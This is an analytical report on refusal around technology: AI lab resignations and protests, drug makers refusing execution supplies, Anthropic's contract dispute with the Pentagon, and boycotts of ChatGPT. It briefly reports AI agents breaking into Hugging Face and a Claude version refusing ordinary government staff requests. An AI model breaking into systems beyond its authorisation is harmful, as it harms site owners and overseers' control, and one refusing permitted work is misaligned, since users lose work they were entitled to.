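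Protest without such evidence had failed before. In 2019 Microsoft refused employees' demand that it cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with headsets for soldiers. But the reporters in 2025 drew on internal Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. Employees' knowledge therefore mattered even if their protests did not, although it is not publicly known whether the sources were connected to the campaign.

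Like KAIST's 2018 promise, the restriction was a small concession. Microsoft enforced an existing rule against one unit and kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data within days of the article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If it did, the surveillance lost a supplier for only a few weeks.

### Why organisations drop AI systems

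Projects that a team quietly drops seldom make the news, unlike protests at Google and Microsoft. Chappidi and Singh (2026) tried to study both in *To Build or Not to Build?* They reviewed about 160 academic papers, reports and news articles, sorted the reasons for abandoning an AI system into six groups, and applied those groups to two sets of cases.

The first set came from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the recorded responses for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", found 143 entries, and kept the 91 in which someone had actually abandoned an AI system. The second set came from an anonymous survey of people who commission, build or oversee AI, recruited through professional networks such as LinkedIn. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems and five more that respondents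 thought the organisation should have abandoned but did not.

| Reason (a case can have several) | Database cases, of 91 | Survey cases, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from staff, users or critics | 45 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational priorities and sponsorship | 10 | 9 |
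| Shortage of money, skills or computing power | 4 | 9 |

Ethical concerns rank first in the database and fifth of six in the survey. The database is meant to record harm, and 85 per cent of its abandoned systems were already in use, so a high count of ethical concerns is to be expected. The survey covers the earlier stage at which a team decides whether to build something, but it is very small and its respondents chose to take part. All three survey cases that involved ethics also had development problems.

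Neither set isolates conscientious refusal by employees. An "ethical concern" can come from a regulator or a newspaper, and the feedback in the database came mostly from affected users, advocacy groups and reporters. Stated reasons can also mislead. When Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics said produced misinformation, a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. In the survey, one employee objected to a tool for reading leases, warning the client that it might make things up, but the client wanted an AI product and went ahead.

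Chappidi and Singh conclude that cost may move organisations more than ethics does, even when a system has known ethical problems. This fits the history of the Strategic Defense Initiative, where insiders who said that the technology did not work gave Congress information that the refusers could not. The finding also suggests that employees who object on principle may get further by documenting a project's expense and any failures. Organisations often give up a system only temporarily. Many respondents expected their organisations to return to the abandoned project, and three said that buying a similar system from outside had looked cheaper or easier.

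### Resigning in public

Employees who resign can withhold their labour only once, but they keep their inside knowledge and, if the terms of leaving allow it, the freedom to talk about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares. Few AI resignations have had so clear an effect. It made speaking out less financially risky for people who left later, but did not directly change the technology.

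New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), summarises their accounts. They described managers who listened earnestly and promised change but did not act, and said that a company might still make departing employees agree not to disparage it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Some left because they feared that the technology would escape control, others because they objected to military work, and others because they thought they could study job losses better from outside.

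Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention than any before it. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, which makes models more capable. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said he was leaving the industry. Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. This made it harder to accuse him of self-interest, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

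Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of rivals, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought that people inside the company sometimes used an exaggerated fear of OpenAI or China to justify pressing on. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he regarded the companies' safety work as real but inadequate, and did not think private companies should make such decisions alone.

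His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders already wanted AI regulated, so the resignation probably affected the timing of his announcement more than his opinion.

Other researchers had resigned over safety without this result. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives more weight to earlier events. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had since announced a solution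 to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Lambert argues that earlier resignations came before conditions were right for a strong reaction. Both explanations imply that the same resignation would have had much less effect a year earlier.

Attention is the only effect anyone has measured. In *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public interest in AI risk, which grew when the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. Coxon may have made it easier for them to do so. But OpenAI had already paused some training in July, and the employees' statement calling for tools to slow AI development came out the same month. Anthropic did not delay its next model until the end of November, and Dario Amodei gave other reasons for the delay.

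David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major products, resigned after three and a half years at the company. He explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI's method of finding problems by releasing systems and then improving its safeguards guarantees failures, which grow as the models do. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his remark that he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

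OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It had made similar commitments after its own incidents, so not much of this can be attributed to Robinson's essay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, notes that in the same week OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that failed its safety tests. The cancellation was public by 29 September, before the essay appeared. Robinson may still have influenced the company while he worked there, but outsiders cannot tell.

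### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the KAIST boycott and the 2023 call for a pause, addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that a company must build advanced AI before China or a less scrupulous rival does, because he thinks nobody is ready to build it safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time.

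Bengio admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved, and suggests that his readers may be doing the same. He grants that people inside AI companies have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting those who leave for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. He says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. An employee who moves there does more than one who only resigns, because the move takes scarce skill from a company and adds it to an alternative. Readers may discount Bengio's advice a little because he is recruiting.

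Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees with much of this but has stayed. The day after Coxon's post, he wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He believes that Anthropic is "trying its best", but says that it has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and is not clearly on track to find one. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, draws on conversations with colleagues to describe a further reason that people who share Hubinger's view often give. If they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Coxon described the mood less kindly to Time, as a resigned belief that the race will happen anyway and the best anyone can do is make their own work as safe as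 possible.

This is George's dilemma, and the answer depends partly on the job. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses someone who was speeding it up, and a less worried replacement will do much the same work. The replacement's attitude matters much more in safety research, because caution is most of what the job requires. Bengio asks everyone who puts safety first to leave, and such people are probably more common in safety research.

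The best evidence for staying comes from OpenAI. In 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. However, one of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled for months to get computing power. The work was already failing when he resigned, so his departure may have ended it or only made its problems public. Robinson's experience also counts against staying. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for change, but that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, let alone make them.

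Employees can also stay and argue. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, describes an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable models safe to release, and that some questioned training new ones at all. Anthropic announced its delay six days later. The timing suggests that internal pressure may have contributed to the decision, but Amodei did not say so. Arguing from inside has its own risks. The Wall Street Journal reported in the autumn that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though no report has linked the dismissals to their views.

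Leaving can also speed up the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, promising to take more care. It has since published a good deal of safety research and become one of the strongest competitors in the race that Coxon and Bengio want to stop. The founders' departure changed the direction of some of the work and very likely sped it up. Coxon avoided this by leaving the industry. Bengio's alternative would avoid it only if LawZero's methods do not help anyone build more capable models.

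Better evidence would come from the companies' records of how long posts stay vacant, who fills them, and whether safety research shrinks when its authors leave, but none of the companies publishes these. Their willingness to pay suggests that they would fill most posts. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. When companies offer this much, a few departures mainly raise the pay of the researchers who remain. Researchers may also have less labor to withhold if models take over more of the research, which is part of what frightened Coxon.

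Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, shortly before Coxon's news became public, and joined METR because he thought the public would not demand restraint unless it could see what AI companies were doing. He wants the companies to report accidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let outsiders check their safety plans. He also thinks they need legal protection, since companies that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust claims. If Anthropic's new openness to outside evaluators lasts, researchers will no longer have to work there to find out how dangerous its models are, which will weaken one of the main reasons for staying.

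## Companies that refuse to supply a use

A company's refusal differs from a worker's mainly in scale. When Google withdrew from Project Maven after its employees protested, the Pentagon had to replace the whole company. A chemist who declines a job deprives the laboratory of one worker, whereas a drug with a single manufacturer leaves the market when that manufacturer stops making it. A company can also refuse one use and keep selling for others, but then it has to control where its product goes after the sale.

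The labour formula from the second section also applies to suppliers. Es measures how readily other suppliers step in, and Ed how readily the buyer goes without. Suppose the buyer is determined and Ed is only 0.1. If other suppliers are plentiful and Es is 3, they replace about 97 per cent of what the refuser sold. If they refuse as well and Es falls to 0.02, they replace about 17 per cent.

Governments are often determined buyers, and they have options that private customers lack. They can change the law to protect a new supplier, punish the company that refused, or make the product themselves.

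### Execution drugs

From the 1980s, American states carried out most executions by injecting three drugs in turn. Sodium thiopental made the prisoner unconscious, pancuronium bromide caused paralysis, and potassium chloride stopped the heart. By 2009 only one American company, Hospira, made thiopental. It halted production that year because of a problem with an ingredient and planned to restart at its factory near Milan. Italian officials wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one because it sold through wholesalers, and in January 2011 it gave up thiopental altogether, so hospitals lost the drug too. Hospira had told states that it disapproved of their use of the drug, but the legal risk in Italy probably influenced its decision at least as much.

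Several states then bought thiopental abroad, from a wholesaler that operated from the back of a driving school in west London. Britain restricted exports in November 2010, and in March 2011 American drug enforcement agents seized Georgia's stock over doubts about how the state had imported it. In 2012 a federal judge ruled that the Food and Drug Administration had to block such imports.

Prisons next turned to pentobarbital, a sedative that vets use to put animals down, for executions. Under pressure from human rights campaigners and investors, its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, began in July 2011 to sell it only through a distributor that screened buyers and turned prisons away. That December the European Union began to require a licence to export drugs of this type that could be used in executions. Missouri turned to propofol, which it needed in very small amounts. American hospitals use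 this anaesthetic about 50 million times a year and import most of it from Europe. Missouri's governor called off an execution in October 2013 for fear that the EU would restrict those exports, which could have cut off the supply to hospitals across the country.

Lain's *Lethal Injection Then and Now* reports that Pfizer, in 2016, was the last major manufacturer to adopt controls to keep its drugs out of executions. That closed the only remaining legal way for states to buy execution drugs from large pharmaceutical companies. By then no large manufacturer was willing to replace one that refused, whereas others were willing to replace the physicists who pledged not to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative. Refusing also cost the companies very little, since executions account for a tiny share of any drug's sales.

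Doctors had been refusing to help with executions for longer. The American Medical Association's ethics code forbids members to take part in them, and in 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology said it would withdraw certification from any member who did. In February 2006 a federal judge let California execute Michael Morales only if it changed its drugs or had an anaesthetist check that he was unconscious. Two anaesthetists agreed, but pulled out shortly before the execution when they learned that they might have to step in if he woke. California found nobody else in time and has not executed anyone since. Lawsuits and, from 2019, a governor's moratorium have kept executions on hold.

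### What the states used instead

Many states went to compounding pharmacies for execution drugs. These are small businesses that mix drugs to order under lighter federal supervision than manufacturers. South Dakota used compounded pentobarbital in 2012, and Texas followed in 2013. The main American pharmacists' association discouraged its members from supplying drugs for executions in 2015, but a state needs only one or two willing pharmacies. To protect suppliers from protest, thirteen states passed secrecy laws between 2011 and 2018, most of which hid the suppliers' names.

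Other states switched drugs. Florida began using midazolam, a sedative related to Valium, in October 2013, and Ohio, Oklahoma and Arizona used it the following year. Some states got drugs by misleading the seller. In 2017 the distributor McKesson accused Arkansas of buying a paralytic from it by pretending it was for medical use. States that bought openly from willing sellers paid high prices, which seem to have done little to deter them. Indiana's governor said in 2025 that a dose of pentobarbital cost the state around $300,000.

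A few states moved away from injection. Five prisoners in Tennessee chose the electric chair between 2018 and 2020, most of them because they feared midazolam more. In January 2024 Alabama executed Kenneth Smith with nitrogen gas, the first execution of its kind in the world. He had survived an attempted injection in 2022 because staff could not find a vein, so the drug shortage was only part of the reason for the change. Several large gas companies have refused to supply nitrogen for executions, but nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the air and would be hard to make scarce. South Carolina has used a firing squad since March 2025, and Idaho made it the main method from July 2026.

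The counts below follow the Death Penalty Information Center, which keeps the standard record.

| Year | Lethal injection | Other methods | Total | Of which Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 44 | 1 electric chair, 1 firing squad | 46 | 17 |
| 2011 | 43 | – | 43 | 13 |
| 2012 | 43 | – | 43 | 15 |
| 2013 | 38 | 1 electric chair | 39 | 16 |
| 2014 | 35 | – | 35 | 10 |
| 2015 | 28 | – | 28 | 13 |
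| 2016 | 20 | – | 20 | 7 |
| 2017 | 23 | – | 23 | 7 |
| 2018 | 23 | 2 electric chair | 25 | 13 |
| 2019 | 20 | 2 electric chair | 22 | 9 |
| 2020 | 16 | 1 electric chair | 17 | 3 |
| 2021 | 11 | – | 11 | 3 |
| 2022 | 18 | – | 18 | 5 |
| 2023 | 24 | – | 24 | 8 |
| 2024 | 22 | 3 nitrogen | 25 | 5 |
| 2025 | 39 | 5 nitrogen, 3 firing squad | 47 | 5 |

### Did refusal reduce executions?

Executions in the United States fell by more than half between 2010 and 2016, as one manufacturer after another stopped supplying drugs for lethal injection. Some of that decline would have happened without the drug shortage, which opponents of the death penalty sometimes credit, because executions had already fallen from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010 and juries were handing down far fewer death sentences.

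Texas offers a rough comparison because it kept finding pentobarbital and never had to stop executions for long. It executed 45 people in 2010–12 and 27 in 2015–17, a fall of 40 per cent. The rest of the country went from 87 to 44, a fall of 49 per cent. If executions in the other states had fallen by the same percentage as in Texas, those states would have executed about 52 people in the later period, so the drug shortage may account for about eight fewer executions over three years. This estimate is crude because Texas had its own reasons for executing fewer people and the other states differed a great deal from one another.

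The effect is much clearer in particular states. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, and officials said they had contacted suppliers more than 1,300 times seeking drugs. In May 2023 the state passed a law hiding its suppliers' identities. It obtained pentobarbital within about four months and executed seven men between September 2024 and November 2025. The refusal gave those men extra years of life, and it may have given others time to win appeals or die naturally. Ohio has executed nobody since July 2018. Its governor paused executions in 2019 over evidence that the state's method caused severe pain. He later said that manufacturers might stop selling Ohio the medicines it buys for patients and prisoners if it used their drugs in executions.

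In 2025 the United States executed 47 people, more than in any year since 2009. Florida accounted for 19 of them, a record for the state, after its governor signed death warrants at an unusual rate. By then the number of executions seems to have depended more on political will than on the supply of drugs.

Lain makes a different case for the refusals. Lethal injection was meant to keep executions out of mind, she argues, but trouble over drugs and failed attempts has kept the death penalty in the news, given prisoners grounds to sue and made states look untrustworthy. This is plausible, but litigation was already delaying executions before the shortage. Lain quotes Richard Dieter, then director of the Death Penalty Information Center, saying in 2008 that challenges to lethal injection had held up more executions than appeals over race or innocence. According to Gallup, support for the death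 penalty has fallen since 2010, but it had been falling since the mid-1990s.

### Did refusal make executions crueller?

Supporters of the death penalty have blamed prisoners' suffering on the companies that refused to supply drugs for executions. In 2014 Dennis McGuire gasped for much of the 25 minutes that Ohio took to kill him with a midazolam combination it had never tried before. Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona, after 15 doses. Midazolam is not a full anaesthetic, and neither state would have used it if thiopental had still been available.

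But lethal injections often went wrong before the shortage. The political scientist Austin Sarat classed about 7 per cent of those up to 2010 as botched, a higher share than for any other method. Lain cites a 2020 study of autopsies in which 84 per cent showed fluid in the lungs, a sign that prisoners may have felt they were drowning. The study covered several combinations of drugs, so the substitutes can't be the only cause. In 2022, when by Lain's account a third of lethal injections were botched, many of the failures happened because staff could not find a vein. Clayton Lockett's 43-minute execution in Oklahoma in 2014 also went wrong mainly because of a badly placed line. If refusal contributed to these failures, it was more likely the doctors' refusal than the manufacturers'.

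The charge of cruelty is therefore strongest for midazolam. Kenneth Smith's execution by nitrogen may also support it, since witnesses saw him shake and heave for several minutes, although Alabama's attorney general called the execution a model for other states. The charge is weak where a state replaced thiopental with a large dose of pentobarbital, as Texas did. Those who make the charge also overlook that officials chose each substitute and could have waited.

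### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon already used and liked Claude, Anthropic's language model, before its dispute with the company began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military customers were looser than the public ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

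Judge Rita Lin found in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the military had deployed it. Drug manufacturers could at least refuse the next shipment to a distributor that broke the rules, but Anthropic would probably not have known of a breach.

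In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not been written to address what AI made possible. By the test in the first section, the objection on weapons is mostly caution, because a better model would resolve it. The objection on surveillance is closer to conscience, since a more capable model would only make the surveillance more thorough.

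On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

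Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws.

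### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and Sam Altman said the department shared OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its belief that humans must remain responsible for the use of force. OpenAI also kept some technical control, since it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved. It argued that this protected people better than Anthropic's contractual limits had, which is somewhat persuasive given what Lin found about those limits.

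The wording on weapons was weaker. It barred OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

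OpenAI's announcement angered some of its staff and users, and a number of the users joined the QuitGPT campaign. On 2 March Altman said the company was amending the agreement and admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new terms prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. They also barred intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from using the models unless the parties changed the contract. Buying data was one of the legal gaps that had worried Amodei, so OpenAI obtained something close to what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance. The wording on weapons did not improve in the same way.

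### The government's reasons

Hegseth argued mainly that decisions about military operations belonged to the president and the American people, not to technology executives, and said that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. The law already limits what the military may do, and on this view a supplier that adds its own limits puts its judgement above that of people whom voters can remove. The Pentagon also denied wanting either use that Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operated "without human involvement".

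Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave practical reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the military would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation, although Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it. Michael also objected to Anthropic airing the dispute in the press during the negotiations.

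After Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, put the case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier of something essential keeping control over its lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the product will work.

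The government's best evidence on that point was a small incident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody claimed the company had meant any harm, but the incident showed that a model's training can interfere with a government user's work without the company intending it. The military used a different version, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. Lin noted that the government had not explained why this testing would miss a hidden limit.

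### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She held that it had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation violated the law it was based on. Congress wrote that law to address the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage military systems, and she did not think a contractor that openly insisted on its terms was an adversary.

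Much of Lin's reasoning was about timing. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic top-secret clearance while the two limits were in force, and the record contained no supply-chain concerns about the company until after Hegseth had announced the designation. On 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract. In court, the government first said it feared that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during an operation, then that it would tamper with a later version. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and her order did not require it to buy anything from Anthropic.

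The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and in April refused to suspend that designation while the case went on. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

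On 25 September the same court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, and said its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

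The judges applied different laws, but they disagreed about the same events. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon should have done so. They dispute whether it may also label the company a security risk. Under the majority's reading, refusing a lawful use can by itself make a supplier a security risk, while under Lin's the government needs evidence that the supplier might sabotage its systems.

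Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Five weeks later the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

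### What the refusal changed in military AI

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's Claude models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. The Pentagon needed only about six months because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold comparable models and accepted its terms, whereas South Carolina spent more than a decade looking for an execution drug because every large manufacturer had refused. In the meantime the Pentagon went on using Claude, and the military confirmed that it was using AI in its conflict with Iran. Nothing public shows that the Pentagon has used any company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and it denied wanting to even before Anthropic refused. As far as is publicly known, then,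 the refusal did not stop an existing practice. It may still matter later if the Pentagon changes its mind and its suppliers' contracts allow these uses.

OpenAI's amendment is the clearest gain. The public row over Anthropic's refusal probably led to it, since few people would otherwise have read OpenAI's terms so closely. Google's agreement in April gave it no veto. But "any lawful use" is now the Pentagon's standard demand, and in June a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without government approval, a model that troops depend on. Depending on how officials apply it, the memo could also restrict the technical safeguards that OpenAI relied on.

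Refusing has become more expensive too. Before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred corporate customers had asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and one partner had replaced Claude with a rival's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. A smaller supplier might not have survived the same treatment. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the appeals ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what could make them a risk.

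The government still wanted what only Anthropic could supply. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to news reports Lin cited, the NSA and NASA began deploying it that month, while White House officials discussed further work with Amodei. Ohio's officials had likewise avoided antagonising companies whose other medicines they needed. A supplier seems best protected when its customer depends on something else it sells.

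### Police face recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three large technology companies withdrew from police face recognition within four days. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition service for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it with a law grounded in human rights.

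IBM, Amazon and Microsoft halted or ruled out sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, but none of them was a major supplier. Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus already held most of the police market and kept selling. Clearview AI, a start-up that had collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, grew quickly. It reported a 26 per cent jump in searches the day after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches. The halts may have made the technology less respectable, and they gave campaigners for local bans a useful example, but there is no sign that police used it less because of them.

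Some of the three refusals have lasted better than others. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract worth about £54.7 million for a biometrics system that was to include face matching for the police and immigration authorities. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. In early 2024 a Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, but Amazon said the project did not breach the suspension. Microsoft tightened its terms in 2024 to stop American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Congress has not passed the law that Microsoft asked for.

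## Users who abstain or boycott

One user leaving has little effect on a company with a billion customers, whereas states had few other suppliers when a drug company stopped selling them drugs for executions. Users' influence depends on how many of them refuse and, because investors bet on future demand, on whether the company expects more to follow.

### How many people refuse AI

In June 2026 the polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults about AI. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42 per cent of them deliberately limited their use of it. They include people who like AI but keep it away from certain tasks, and members of Generation Z were more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit it. The most common reason for limiting use, chosen by 29 per cent, was concern about data privacy, security and compliance.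 The mention of compliance suggests that some of them were thinking of their employers' rules. Another 22 per cent preferred to keep working as they already did. By the test in the first section, most of this is caution or habit, since better safeguards would address the worry about data.

People who have never used AI may not have refused it. In a Pew survey from early 2025, about two-thirds of American adults had never used ChatGPT, but roughly a fifth had heard nothing about it. The share who have never tried it has surely fallen since. The King's researchers found that people who chose not to use AI had the skills to use it, so few of them count as excluded in Wyatt's terms.

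Moral refusal is harder to find, and the most careful count of it covers a small group. For *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), O'Brien, Parker and colleagues questioned 868 scientists who write code for their research. They asked those who had never tried AI coding tools, or had stopped using them, to explain why in their own words, and sorted the 210 answers by theme.

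Ethical concerns came up in 45 of the answers, or 21 per cent. The scientists objected to AI's effect on the environment, the conduct of AI companies and the use of other people's work for training, which one called "basically theft". The same number worried that AI would stop them from learning to program properly. Slightly fewer said they did not need the tools (42), found that they saved no time (41) or did not trust their accuracy (40). Only ten mentioned privacy, the leading concern in the British poll, perhaps because the British respondents chose from a list while the scientists wrote their own answers.

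Those 45 scientists are about 5 per cent of the survey's respondents. The sample was not random, and nearly all of it came from American universities, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public. It also leaves out people who use AI less because of moral doubts but haven't given it up. Still, the share of people who refuse AI on principle is probably several times smaller than 42 per cent.

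Use has kept growing in the meantime. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI announced 1.2 billion in September 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's method can count someone with two accounts twice, so the number of people is lower. A large part of the population could also cut back without lowering the weekly total, because someone who stops asking ChatGPT about their health but still asks it for recipes remains a weekly user.

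### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI product, began after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a fund supporting President Trump. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* lists the gift among the reasons people gave for leaving ChatGPT. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that others objected because the US immigration agency ICE screened job applicants with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. The campaign had about 17,000 pledges in February 2026, before OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon. Within days of the agreement, its support grew to millions by QuitGPT's own count.

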